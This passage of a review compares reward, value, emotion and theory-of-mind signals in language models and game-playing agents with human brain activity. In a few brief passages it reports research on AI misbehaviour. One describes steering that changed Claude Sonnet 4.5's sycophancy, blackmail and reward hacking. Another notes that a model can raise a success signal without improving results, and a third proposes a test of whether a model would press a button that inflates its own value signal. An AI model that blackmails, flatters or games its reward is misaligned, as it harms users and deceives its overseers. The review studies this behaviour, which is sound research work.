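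A third task had no rewards. The model read the names of places visited on a random walk through a network and had to predict the next name. Temporal-difference learning can also be used to learn which places tend to follow which, by treating each visit much like a reward. Demircan and colleagues found a feature that correlated at 0.60 with the prediction error from this kind of learning. Switching off the best-matching feature lowered the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

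A temporal-difference signal in a language model can therefore relate to the model's own points, another agent's rewards, or something that isn't a reward. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that the match with temporal-difference learning was imperfect, that they studied only this model in detail, and that their autoencoders were specific to each task.

### The "reward subsystem"

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) draw a more explicit parallel with the brain, reporting that language models contain "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". They use "neuron" to mean one of the thousands of numbers that make up a model's internal activity at a given layer.

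Xu and colleagues define value as the chance that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from its current point. To find neurons that carry this information, they trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from the model's activity whether its answer would be correct. The probe predicted about as well after they removed the 99% of its inputs that it relied on least. They call the remaining inputs value neurons.

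Xu and colleagues measured the value neurons' predictions by the chance that a question the model would answer correctly received a higher score than one it would get wrong, so guessing would give 0.50. Before the model had written anything, the value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for one of the four models it did better than the value neurons on both sets. Once a model had finished its answer, the value neurons mostly scored above 0.80.

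Xu and colleagues next silenced the top 1% of value neurons, one layer at a time, by setting them to zero. The model had 7 billion connections and had learned through reinforcement learning to solve mathematical problems. For comparison, they silenced equal numbers of neurons chosen at random or by Wanda, a method for identifying important parts of a network. The intact model solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500.

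| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Without random neurons | Without neurons chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Silencing value neurons in layer 2 also reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8%, and on a set of science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%. Factual recall hardly changed, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may therefore be specifically related to reward.

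A simpler possibility is that a long solution gives the damage more chances to cause a mistake. If the damage spoiled 2% of steps, a one-step answer would be unaffected 98% of the time, but a 50-step solution only 36% of the time. Xu and colleagues also tested factual recall only with layer 2 silenced, where the damage to mathematics was mildest. The 1.2% accuracy with layer 5 silenced could mean that the model was no longer producing sensible text.

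The "dopamine neurons" track changes in the chance of success. Xu and colleagues divided each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish the solution many times from the end of each paragraph. If 30% of the attempts starting just before a paragraph succeeded and 80% of those starting just after it did, the prediction error for that paragraph was about 0.5. They then trained another probe to predict these errors. One neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model reached a crucial step and dipped when the model made a mistake.

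The match was modest. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual errors averaged 0.28 across layers, even though Xu and colleagues considered only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points. Still, using the best layer's probe to choose among four possible next paragraphs raised average accuracy across three models to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

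Xu and colleagues describe the silencing experiments as preliminary rather than conclusive evidence of cause. They note that a probe trained on a different set of answers might pick out different neurons, and that the chosen neurons might overlap with ones that have very large activity. In layer 2, silencing value neurons did more harm than silencing any of several other kinds of unusually active or influential neuron, but they still list the possible overlap as an open problem. They have not studied models with more than 32 billion parameters, or tasks such as open-ended writing in which success is hard to score. They also say that the neurons' names are an analogy and do not establish a correspondence with biological neurons. They word their conclusion less cautiously, writing that the experiments "confirm" that value neurons are tied to reward.

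### A forecast or a goal

When the home side scores, a football fan raises their estimate of its chance of winning, whichever side they support. A record of these estimates would show them rising and falling with events in the match, but wouldn't show which result the fan wanted.

Xu and colleagues' method has the same limitation. They trained their value probe with a target of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If they had reversed the targets, the probe would have learned to predict wrong answers, and it could have used the same neurons with the signs of its final weights reversed. They ranked neurons by the size of the probe's weights and ignored the signs, so they would probably have found much the same neurons. A model whose goal was to give wrong answers would also need to represent whether its answers were right.

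Some of these neurons carried the information before the model had any reinforcement learning for mathematics. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of value neurons in the original model with those in two versions trained further with rewards for correct answers. About 44% were the same in each comparison, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Forecasting success could help a model predict text, because a solution that is going wrong tends to continue differently from one going well.

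The silencing experiments suggest that the model uses these neurons when it solves problems, but a system can use a forecast without wanting the predicted outcome. In the paragraph-selection experiment, a separate program chose among the paragraphs.

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) provides evidence that a similar signal affects behaviour. The researchers trained language models to cross a maze made of emoji, rewarding them for reaching one kind and penalising them for reaching another. They chose emoji with no obvious emotional meaning, such as a set square and a card index. They then found the directions in the models' activity that were associated with rewarded and punished moves.

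*How's it going*, Han's summary of the work, reports that adding these directions to a model's activity in unrelated tasks changed its confidence, how often it backtracked, and how positive its answers were. Activity along the same axis also tracked whether the model was right about mathematics and general knowledge. These results held in models that had never seen the maze, so training had made use of a signal the models already had. The effects remained when the researchers swapped the rewarded and punished emoji. A model can therefore use the same internal signal to pursue either the set square emoji or the card index emoji, depending on which is rewarded.

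Changing the axis changes what the model does, so the axis is more than a passive forecast. It might still represent only how well the current task is going. Han doubts that the trained models liked the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though he did not test this rigorously.

A signal that predicts success can be a poor training target, because a model can learn to raise the signal without improving the result it predicts. In *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL*, a small experiment posted on LessWrong, a direction in a model's activity correlated with correct answers at about 0.51. When the experimenter used that direction as the reward for further training, the model scored 11 percentage points lower on mathematics than a version rewarded through sparse autoencoder features. This is weak evidence, since the test had only 100 questions.

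Xu and colleagues suggest steering the value neurons and measuring the effect on how well the model does. To find out whether the model acts for success, researchers would also need to measure its choices. They could offer it two puzzles of similar difficulty and let it decide which to attempt, without telling it to succeed. While it read puzzle A, they would raise its value neurons to create a false forecast of success, and they would confirm that it now gave itself a better chance on A. What it did next would depend on what it was trying to do:

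| What the model is trying to do | Effect of the false forecast |
|---|---|
| Answer correctly | Chooses A more often |
| Answer wrongly | Chooses A less often |
| Neither | Reports more confidence in A but chooses as before |

Raising the activity of random neurons would show whether any disturbance had the same effect. The researchers could also make A harder to choose, for instance by requiring a tedious task first, to see how much the model would give up for a better chance of success. They could also ask the model to fail. If its choices reversed, the model would be using its forecast to pursue whatever goal the prompt supplied. If it kept choosing puzzles it expected to solve, across many prompts and even when it had to give something up, that would be evidence of a goal of its own.

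Even then, the model might be motivated by the signal rather than by correct answers. Demircan and colleagues showed that a language model can learn from rewards within a single prompt, so researchers could test this by letting it discover a button that increases the activity of its value neurons without improving its answers. A model motivated by correct answers would have no reason to keep pressing the button once it learned that its answers were no better.

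## Game-playing agents compared with human brain activity

Networks that play video games seem like the best test of whether similar activity in brains and networks goes with similar goals. Developers reward these networks for scoring points, and the networks select actions that tend to do so, whereas it is hard to say whether a language model has any goals. A person can also play the same game in a brain scanner.

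### From the screen to an action

Most of these studies use a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network takes in the last four frames of the game, which together show how things are moving. For each possible action, it outputs a Q-value, which is its estimate of that action's value. It learns these estimates by a form of temporal-difference learning and plays by choosing the action with the highest Q-value.

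In the driving game Enduro, players earn a point for each car they overtake. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and there is a slow car just ahead on the right:

| Action | What the network expects | Q-value | Q-value minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | Overtakes one car in 3 steps and another in 6 | 1.26 | +0.53 |
| Brake | Overtakes one car in 5 steps | 0.59 | −0.14 |
| Steer right | Crashes, then overtakes one car in 10 steps | 0.35 | −0.38 |

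A network playing a driving game takes in frames from the screen and outputs Q-values, which estimate how many points each action, such as steering left, will lead to. Units in the hidden layers between the two come to respond to things such as cars and the edges of the road. The network learns to represent these things without being told to, because they help it predict points. Reward therefore shapes its representations, unlike those of a network trained to label photographs.

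### Six people playing Atari games

Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, used fMRI to scan six people as they played Pong, Enduro and Space Invaders. Each person played for four and a half hours, split equally between the games. The researchers trained a DQN on each game without any human data, then gave it the frames each person had seen.

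When a person moved left or right, the network tended to give that direction the higher value. A simple classifier could also identify the person's direction from the network's hidden layers, with 84% accuracy in Enduro, 75% in Pong and 68% in Space Invaders, compared with 50% for guessing.

Encoding models based on the hidden layers predicted activity best in the posterior parietal cortex and the rest of the dorsal visual stream. This pathway runs from the visual cortex towards the top of the brain and helps guide movement. The models also predicted activity in motor areas. Cross and colleagues compared the DQN with four alternatives: the player's hand movements, a compressed version of the pixels, a DQN trained on a different game, and a network that learned to compress and reconstruct the frames without reward. The DQN did better than all four in every participant but one.

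Training on a game's rewards therefore seems to have made the network's representations more like the players'. In Pong, the researchers could identify fairly precisely what the two had in common. They labelled the positions of the ball and paddles and the ball's velocity in every frame, then used RSA to compare these labels with the network. The correlation was 0.06 for the raw pixels but 0.53 and 0.55 for the network's last two hidden layers. Similarity patterns in the players' visual, parietal and motor areas also correlated with the labels.

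The researchers then looked for brain activity that matched the action values themselves. They found it in the premotor cortex and supplementary motor area, which help prepare movements, and in the primary visual and motor cortex. The match in motor areas was significant in all six people for Enduro, five for Pong and three for Space Invaders.

For this analysis, Cross and colleagues subtracted the average Q-value from each action's Q-value, as in the last column of the table. If the road cleared and every action became worth 2 points more, that column would not change. The analysis could therefore find activity related to which move was better, but it was not designed to find activity related to how well the game was going. That activity would more likely be found in the valuation circuitry.

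### A filter that detected the score

Each of the 64 filters in a DQN's third layer detects a particular visual pattern anywhere on the screen. In Enduro, a filter that detected cars and the sides of the road was among the best predictors of brain activity in all six participants. A filter that detected the score at the bottom of the screen was among the worst in five of them.

Cross and colleagues copied the same picture of the scoreboard into every Enduro frame before giving it to the network, so the network's input did not show the score changing. This suggests a simpler explanation for the result than players concentrating on the road and having little interest in the score. They replaced the scoreboard because Enduro stops awarding points once a player has overtaken enough cars (200 on the first level), and flags appear on the scoreboard. When the flags were in the frame, the network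 predicted no further reward and its Q-values became meaningless, although the players still had to steer and avoid other cars.

The filter therefore received a score that never changed, so it could have predicted very little of anyone's brain activity, however closely they watched their points. Its poor result is almost no evidence about whether the players cared about the score.

### Networks that play better

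In *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2026) repeated the comparison with 23 people and three generations of game-playing network. The baseline was an ordinary DQN. Ape-X, a later system, learned from many copies of the game at once. SEED, the most advanced, also had a memory for earlier parts of the game.

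| | Baseline DQN | Ape-X | SEED | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in Breakout | 43 | 470 | 768 | 70 |
| Average score in Space Invaders | 761 | 2,571 | 3,627 | 1,347 |
| Average score in Enduro | 373 | 500 | 500 | 313 |
| Frames seen in training | 60 million | 800 million | 40 billion | |

All three networks predicted activity better in the dorsal stream than in the ventral stream, which supports object recognition. SEED was the most accurate in every region studied, and its lead was largest in areas such as the parietal and premotor cortex.

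Better play did not guarantee a closer match to brain activity. Ape-X scored about 11 times as many points as the baseline in Breakout, but averaged over the three games, it predicted brain activity hardly any better. Most of SEED's advantage came from the layer after its memory, and Haberland and colleagues suggest that the memory helped. But SEED also received its latest reward as an input and trained on 50 times as many frames as Ape-X, so it is unclear from this study which difference mattered.

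In *Advances in deep reinforcement learning enable better predictions of human behavior* (2025), the same researchers had already used Q-values from each of the three networks to predict when another 23 players would press each button. SEED did best again, with a correlation of 0.48 in Enduro compared with 0.30 for the baseline.

All three networks learned from essentially the same game points, so if they had a goal, it was the same one. Yet they matched people's brain activity to different degrees. A better match in these studies therefore doesn't indicate that a network's goal is closer to the players'.

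### Moving a mouse's reward

Researchers can learn more by changing the reward and checking whether a brain and a network change in the same way. Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues did this with mice in *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* (2022). Thirsty mice earned a drop of water by using a joystick to move an object into a target zone in the middle of a small arena. The researchers also trained 1,620 versions of an actor-critic agent on the same task. One of the agent's outputs estimates the value of the current situation, and another chooses the action.

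In the agents that did best, many units came to represent value or the choice of direction. Of the six areas of mouse cortex recorded, the posterior parietal cortex was the most similar to the agents. Suppressing activity there with light reduced the mice's success rate to 77% of its usual level.

The only reward came at the end of each trial, so the value of a position depended on how soon the object would reach the target. With a γ of 0.9, a position two steps away is worth 0.81 and one ten steps away is worth 0.35. A neuron that seems to represent value might therefore only represent distance. To separate the two, Suhaimi and colleagues gave ten times as much water in one half of the target zone as in the other. In both the mice and the agents, the units that responded to particular positions became concentrated on the side with the larger reward. In another test, the researchers withheld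 the water on a random half of the trials. About 45% of the neurons tuned to the target zone still responded there, so they were not just reacting to the water.

This is better evidence of a shared way of representing value than a high encoding score alone. Suhaimi and colleagues still warn that such similarities "by no means prove that the brain uses the same algorithm", because an animal could acquire some of the same representations by learning to predict what it will sense next. The mice and the agents also had very different reasons to move the object. A mouse would presumably stop once it had drunk enough, whereas the agent has no thirst.

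### Networks that imitate one player

Reward may not be necessary for a good match between a network and brain activity. Kemtur, Paugam and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral imitation with artificial neural networks leads to personalized models*, scanned four people for between five and seven hours each as they played Shinobi III, a ninja game from 1993. The players had different styles. One ran through the levels, killing enemies with jump kicks and a sword, while another preferred to walk and throw fireballs from a distance.

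The researchers trained a separate network to imitate each player by predicting, from the frames, which of 128 button combinations the player would press. The networks were right 62–68% of the time on sessions left out of their training, but only about 35% of the time when they had been trained on a different player.

Each player's own network also predicted that player's brain activity best. Kemtur and colleagues compared it with the network of the player who behaved most similarly, and found that it predicted activity significantly better in 6%, 26%, 35% and 37% of brain regions in the four players, mostly in areas involved in vision, touch and movement. It also did better than the raw pixels, the button presses and an untrained network.

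These networks learned only from the players' moves and never received a reward. The researchers also cropped the score, health and ammunition out of the frames. Yet the networks matched brain activity best in much the same regions as the reward-trained DQNs of Cross and colleagues.

A player's style may reflect their motivation. One who walks and throws fireballs may care more about staying alive than finishing quickly, or may not be very good at jump kicks. The four players had practised for between 7 and 27 hours before the scans, and the one who preferred fireballs had practised least. A network that imitates their moves would capture the style whichever explanation is right. The networks also predicted activity poorly in the deep parts of the brain, including the striatum, but the scans were noisy there.

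### Reasoning models that had not trained on the games

In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (2023), Tomov and colleagues scanned the brains of 32 people who were learning simple games on a grid. Every object was a coloured square, so players had to find out by experiment whether, say, an orange square was a key or something that would kill their character. They compared the scans with a deep Q-network (DQN) and with EMPA, a program that works out explicit rules for each game. EMPA's rules matched the brain activity better than the DQN did.

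Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, found seven mistakes in the code for the original DQN. One mistake limited the network to two of its six actions when it explored at random. The team corrected the code and tuned the network separately for each game. In their analysis, EMPA's rules still matched activity better than the DQN did in 19 of 23 brain regions.

Both did far worse than large reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Botos and colleagues tested Qwen and DeepSeek models without training them on the games. They turned what each player had seen into text listing every object's colour and position, and recorded each model's activity at the end of the text, before it could reason or choose a move.

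In visual areas, the best reasoning models predicted brain activity in 21 players with a correlation of about 0.07 to 0.10, while every reinforcement-learning agent stayed below 0.015. The reasoning models also predicted activity roughly ten times as well as the agents in the other regions, including the striatum. They predicted activity more than six times as well as untrained copies of the same models.

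Even the highest of these correlations accounts for only about 1% of the variation in brain activity. Botos and colleagues could not calculate a noise ceiling because they had no repeated recordings to compare. In most games, nearly every player had made a unique sequence of moves within 10 to 15 steps. They point out that their correlations are within the range that an earlier study found in people listening to stories.

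The models' lead over the reinforcement-learning agents in the striatum may not mean that the models processed reward in a similar way to the players. Some of that lead could come from the models' input text, which included the score and the outcome of the last attempt, while the agents received only a grid of objects. The models were also reading about another player's game, not choosing moves themselves.

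Botos and colleagues tested what the match depended on. Shuffling the order of the model's activity within a game reduced the match substantially, so the match depended on what was happening at each moment. Cutting the game history to a tenth of its length reduced the match only slightly. Telling the model the rules made little difference, although knowing them should help anyone planning how to win. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match comes from how the models represent the current state of the game and not from learning or planning.

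The models' performance in the games supports this. They solved only 13–31% of the levels with their reasoning switched off, as it was in the brain comparison, while people solved 75%. Switching off reasoning lowered DeepSeek V3.2's share from 65% to 18%. Across all models and agents, those that learned at a more human pace tended to match the brain better, but the reasoning model with the best match was not one of the best players.

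### Why the results differ

Cross and colleagues found that a reward-trained network matched players' brain activity better than the alternatives, while Botos and colleagues found that such networks hardly matched it. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Cross and colleagues did not test a language model. But that doesn't explain why the reinforcement-learning agents of Botos and colleagues did no better than language models with random connections.

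Prior knowledge may be part of the explanation. The reasoning models had already been trained on a huge amount of text, much of it about objects, places and probably games, while the reinforcement-learning agents were trained from scratch. The agents also received a different kind of input, and it is hard to separate the effect of describing a game in words from the effect of knowing what the words mean.

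The games also differed. Pong mostly tests reactions, and the DQN that Cross and colleagues used played it about as well as a person. The grid games are puzzles, and the DQN in *Reason to Play* solved only 28% of their levels. Differences in the statistical controls are a less likely explanation, because the reasoning models kept their lead when Botos and colleagues used a simpler regression without those controls.

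How researchers tested the encoding models may also matter. Cross and colleagues fitted them to some sessions of a game and tested them on other sessions of the same game, as did Haberland and colleagues. Botos and colleagues tested them on levels with new layouts and sometimes new objects. A network whose representations worked only for familiar situations would do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

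In *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame leads to brittle brain encoding*, Paugam, Pinsard and colleagues (2026) compared networks trained through reinforcement learning, imitation or image recognition. They tested how well each network matched the brain activity of people playing Super Mario Bros., both on levels used in training and on new ones. Botos and colleagues describe the result as a fragile match, close to that of untrained networks. Harel (2025), in *Brittle Brain Encoding*, had not expected such networks to truly converge with the brain, because reinforcement-learning agents often fail after minor changes that would not trouble a person.

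In an earlier conference paper on Super Mario Bros., Paugam (2024) compared three networks: one trained by reward to play the game, one trained to predict video of people playing, and one trained only to classify photographs. The photograph network matched the players' brain activity best and generalized best to new levels, although it was never trained to play or given any reward. Training on broad data may therefore improve the match to brain activity more than sharing the player's objective does.

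### The score as an assigned goal

These studies mainly measured how brains and networks represent what is on the screen and what to do next. The networks' action values come closer to motivation because they rank some actions above others. Suppose a player in the scanner wants to lose at Pong quickly so that he can go home. He has to follow the ball as carefully to miss it as he would to hit it, so a DQN's hidden layers might predict the activity in his visual cortex as well as they would for a player who wanted to win. But he would keep making the moves to which the DQN gave the lowest values, so comparing those values with his moves would show that he was trying to lose.

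The people Cross and colleagues scanned tended to make the moves to which the network assigned higher values, so they were probably trying to do well at the game. But the researchers had given both the same goal, by rewarding the network for points and asking people to play a game in which the object is to score points. Such an experiment can show that people and networks pursue the same goal when both are given it, but not that either would have chosen it.

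The points also had different roles for the network and the human players. They were the network's entire reward function. Haberland and colleagues paid their participants a bonus of about €4 to €16 per game, depending on the score, and participants in Tomov and colleagues' dataset could also earn a bonus. Cross and colleagues paid a flat $40 a day, so their players earned nothing extra by playing well, and perhaps played well because they enjoyed it or had agreed to.

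In Enduro, the difference became visible whenever the flags appeared. For the next couple of minutes, the players could win no more points but still had a car to drive, while the network's values were no longer a sensible basis for choosing one move over another. Cross and colleagues had good reason to hide the flags from the network, since they were studying how people represent the road. Those minutes would have been the most interesting part of the game for someone studying motivation.

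## Language model features and brain activity in social, emotional and moral tasks

Researchers have also compared language models with the brain activity of people watching emotional videos, working out what someone else believed, or judging whether an action was wrong. These tasks are close to what people value, since most people care more about whether their friends are happy or someone has cheated them than about their score in Space Invaders. A match in one of these tasks might therefore seem to be good evidence of shared motivation.

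But a network can match brain activity for several reasons. Suppose a man in a scanner watches a video of a dog pulling a roast chicken off a kitchen table. His brain represents the content of the video, such as the dog and the chicken. It also represents an appraisal, a judgement of how good, bad, funny or frightening something is. He may realise that most people would find the video funny but that the cook would not. If the chicken is his own dinner, some of his brain activity will also accompany an urge to get up and save it, which is motivation. A network could match his brain activity by sharing content, appraisal or motivation. Because these usually occur together, a high score doesn't show which of them the network shares.

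### Emotional videos

Much of the evidence about emotion comes from one set of brain scans. For *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed* (2020), Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues used fMRI to scan five people as they watched 2,181 short, silent videos of things such as cute animals, landscapes and car crashes. Other people had already rated the videos for 34 emotions, such as joy and horror, and on 14 broader scales, such as pleasantness.

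The researchers built encoding models from the emotion ratings and from two descriptions of the videos' content. One was the output of an object-recognition network, and the other was a set of labels from human raters, such as "cats", "indoor" and "sports". The emotion ratings predicted brain activity better than either description in several regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex that belong to the valuation circuitry.

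Content alone therefore probably doesn't explain the match in these regions, unless the descriptions left out something important. But the viewers' own feelings may not explain it either. Horikawa and colleagues point out that the ratings came from other people, and that some of the regions overlap with those involved in thinking about other people's minds. A viewer could recognise that a landscape would fill people with awe without feeling awe himself.

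Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, used the same scans to test two AI models. They gave 2,180 of the videos to Qwen2-VL, which can process both video and text, and captions of the videos to Llama 3.1, which can process only text. In each trial, the model had to pick which of three videos evoked a noticeably different emotional response from the other two. Qwen2-VL made about 7.1 million of these choices and Llama about 5.5 million.

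The researchers then found a list of 30 numbers, x, for each video that best explained a model's choices. In their formula, the probability that videos i and j are the similar pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is

P = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Suppose i shows a dog stealing a chicken, j shows a cat falling off a sofa and k shows a car crash. If xᵢ·xⱼ is 2 and the other two products are 0.5, the car crash has a 0.69 probability of being the odd one out.

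To compare the models with people, Du and colleagues used the existing ratings to calculate which video people would have picked, then derived lists of numbers from these simulated choices in the same way. In an RSA, the lists from Qwen2-VL matched the viewers' brain activity better than those from the human ratings or from Llama. Its advantage was clear in regions including the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), the hippocampus and high-level visual cortex. In places, its score reached 160% of that of the human ratings.

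The paper's title describes this as representing emotion "more accurately than human self-reports", but the self-reports came from 9 to 17 strangers for each video, not from the viewers whose brain activity was measured. The viewers' own ratings might have matched their brain activity better than the strangers' ratings or the model's choices did.

The content of the videos may also explain much of Qwen2-VL's advantage. The prompt asked it to describe each video as well as its emotional response, and it had access to visual details that ratings and captions leave out. It was no better than Llama at reproducing people's emotion labels. When the researchers used the lists to sort videos into 27 emotions, the right emotion was among the three closest 70% of the time for Qwen2-VL and 72% for Llama. Closer agreement with people about which emotion a video evokes therefore probably doesn't explain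 why Qwen2-VL was more similar to the brain.

Du and colleagues think that visual information gives a model more brain-like concepts of emotion, noting that Qwen2-VL separated romance from sexual desire while Llama did not. That could be part of the explanation, but visual features can also carry a lot of information about emotion. *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images* describes work by Kragel and colleagues, who could distinguish videos that evoked 11 different emotions better from activity in visual cortex than from activity elsewhere in the cortex.

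A smaller concern is that, for the RSA, Du and colleagues used only the videos whose brain responses an encoding model could predict best. This might favour whichever features that model used, but encoding models that did not depend on this selection showed a similar advantage for Qwen2-VL. The paper also gives the number of videos used as 100 in one sentence and 1,000 in the next.

The researchers also used the 30 numbers to edit videos. Raising the number most closely associated with fear turned a video of a peaceful campfire into one of a vehicle leaping through flames. This shows that the number is related to what frightening scenes contain, but not that a model with a high value for fear would avoid fires.

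### A V-shaped map of emotions

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) studied how language models organise emotions. They gave the models Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions such as joy and anger, then trained classifiers on the models' activity to distinguish each pair of emotions. The more accurate the classifier, the further apart they placed the two emotions on a map. They used only comments whose emotion the model had named correctly, about 19% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Mistral-7B.

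The maps were roughly V-shaped, with neutral comments at the point of the V, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. People's ratings of emotion words can form a similar shape, because people tend to rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions as more arousing. The maps matched such ratings significantly in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

Choi and Weber then made a similar map from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The recordings came from 123 people watching 28 film clips that evoked four positive emotions, four negative emotions and a neutral state. This map was also V-shaped. But Choi and Weber state that the resemblance "does not constitute evidence of shared cognitive encoding" and that they used only one set of recordings.

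Their caution is justified, because the models read comments while the people watched films, and the two maps have only a general shape in common. Each emotion also had only about three clips, so the classifiers might have learned to recognise the clips by their sights and sounds. *Naturalistic Stimuli in Affective Neuroimaging*, a review, warns that if joyful scenes tend to be brighter, brain activity during joy may partly reflect the brightness.

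As with Vera and Otto, even a perfect match would not show the direction of anyone's preferences, because swapping the two arms of a V leaves its shape unchanged.

Researchers can learn more about what emotion representations do by changing them. Choi and Weber report that adding emotion directions to a model's activity changes the emotional tone of the sentences it writes. They also describe a study by Sofroniew and colleagues in which adding such directions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 affected sycophancy, blackmail and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). These representations can therefore influence a model's actions, which makes them more like motivation. But the evidence for this influence comes from the interventions, and the resemblance to EEG adds little to it.

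### Tracking what other people believe

Charles leaves his wallet on a shop counter, and it falls on the floor while he is away. When he comes back, he will look on the counter. To work this out, a reader needs theory of mind, the ability to represent what other people believe and want. In *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023) gave language models 76 stories of this kind, and in half of them a character had a false belief.

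They compared the models with recordings of 212 neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of people who had answered questions about similar stories. Of these neurons, 49 (23%) fired differently depending on whether the character's belief was true or false. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that the neurons encoded the scenario correctly 72% of the time when participants answered correctly, but only 56% when they answered wrongly.

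In models with at least 12 billion connections, an average of 3.9% of units in the most responsive layer distinguished true beliefs from false ones, compared with 0.6% in smaller models. Jamali and colleagues counted a unit if the difference reached the usual 0.05 level of significance. The 3.9% may be above chance, even though about 5% of units would pass this test by chance if the stories were independent. The stories came in pairs with very similar wording, which makes chance passes rarer, and shuffling the words of each story significantly reduced the percentage in the large models.

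Classifiers that used all the units in a layer did better, correctly identifying whether a belief was true or false 75% of the time in the large models and 67% in the smaller ones, compared with 55% when the words were in random order. The smaller models' activity therefore contained some information about the belief, but their answers about what a character with a false belief would think or do were no better than chance.

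Jamali and colleagues describe a "striking resemblance" between the models and the brain. But they mainly compared how many model units and neurons responded, and did not map one system's activity onto the other's. The match also concerns the story's content, which includes Charles's belief. A stranger who knows where Charles will look can use that knowledge to help him by pointing to the floor, or can wait for him to give up and then keep the wallet.

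Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*. They used high-resolution fMRI recordings of eight people who had listened to 200 varied sentences three times each. They extracted features from the activity of Gemma 2, a small Google model, with a sparse autoencoder and used those features to predict the brain activity.

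Some voxels responded reliably to the sentences, but their responses hardly depended on how difficult or concrete a sentence was. The same few features predicted the responses of 32 of these voxels well. The features included ones for descriptions of people, talk about emotions and relationships, and pronouns such as "his" and "our".

The researchers then searched another 1,490 voxels for the same pattern, regardless of location. In five of the eight participants, they found 178 voxels that fitted it, and 143 of these (80%) were in a part of the left TPJ that usually responds when people think about other minds. That area contained only 23% of the voxels that the features predicted well but with a different pattern. In the other three participants, they found few or no voxels that fitted the pattern.

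The location suggests a link with theory of mind, but Lepori and colleagues did not confirm this with a localiser, a short task that shows which voxels in a person's brain are active during a particular kind of thinking. Casto and colleagues recommend localisers because the same function can be in slightly different places in different brains.

The features mostly describe content. For example, one of the phrases that most strongly activated the people feature was about a woman who had worked under a chef who resigned. If this feature predicts brain activity well, that suggests the listener's brain registered that a sentence was about people, but it doesn't show how the listener felt about them.

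An instruction can also change how well a model matches brain regions associated with social thinking. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* compared versions of a model that each specialised in one of six types of thinking, including social thinking. In one test, the researchers created the specialists with prompts alone and compared them with brain recordings of three people listening to stories. The social specialist was the best or second best of the six at predicting activity in social regions relative to the rest of the brain. Prompts that made the model an expert on zebra stripes or typewriter restoration did not produce a similar pattern.

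A prompt does not alter a model's connections, and the specialists' average accuracy across the brain hardly changed. The same network can therefore match activity in social brain regions better or worse depending on what the prompt asks it to focus on. If telling a model to think about people can improve the match, a close match is poor evidence that the model cares about them.

### Training on moral judgements

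Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether training on brain activity could make a model's moral reasoning more human. They used fMRI recordings from an experiment by Koster-Hale and colleagues, in which people read short scenarios describing deliberate violations or accidents and rated how wrong the action was on a four-point scale.

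The researchers fine-tuned four BERT-type models with between 108 million and 864 million connections. They trained them on everyday moral questions from a benchmark called ETHICS, on the fMRI recordings, or on both. These are the average encoding accuracies for three of the networks:

| Network | Before fine-tuning | After moral questions | After moral questions and fMRI together |
|---|---|---|---|
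| BERT-large | 0.217 | – | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.145 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.266 | 0.273 |

The standard deviation of each score was about 0.1, so the changes were small by comparison. Training the networks on the questions and recordings one after the other did not help either. The lowest DeBERTa score, 0.237, came from training on the fMRI recordings first and the moral questions second.

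Training on moral questions improved the networks' answers to other moral questions, but adding the fMRI recordings did not consistently improve them further. On the harder set of test questions, RoBERTa averaged 65.7% after training on moral questions alone and 66.1% after training on both. DeBERTa averaged 59.5% and 51.8%, though results varied widely between runs.

Karpov and colleagues also included visual regions as a control, and the networks predicted activity in regions associated with morality or theory of mind no better than in these visual regions. Even the scores before fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence of a specifically moral match between the networks and the brain. The scores might reflect more general features of the scenarios, such as their wording or when people read each sentence.

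The failure doesn't rule out the approach. The networks were small even for 2024, and Karpov and colleagues think future researchers will need more brain recordings of moral reasoning. But even success would not have been evidence of shared motivation. A network that predicted both the participants' judgements and their brain activity would share some of their appraisals, but research on psychopathy suggests that someone can know what others consider wrong without being much moved by it.

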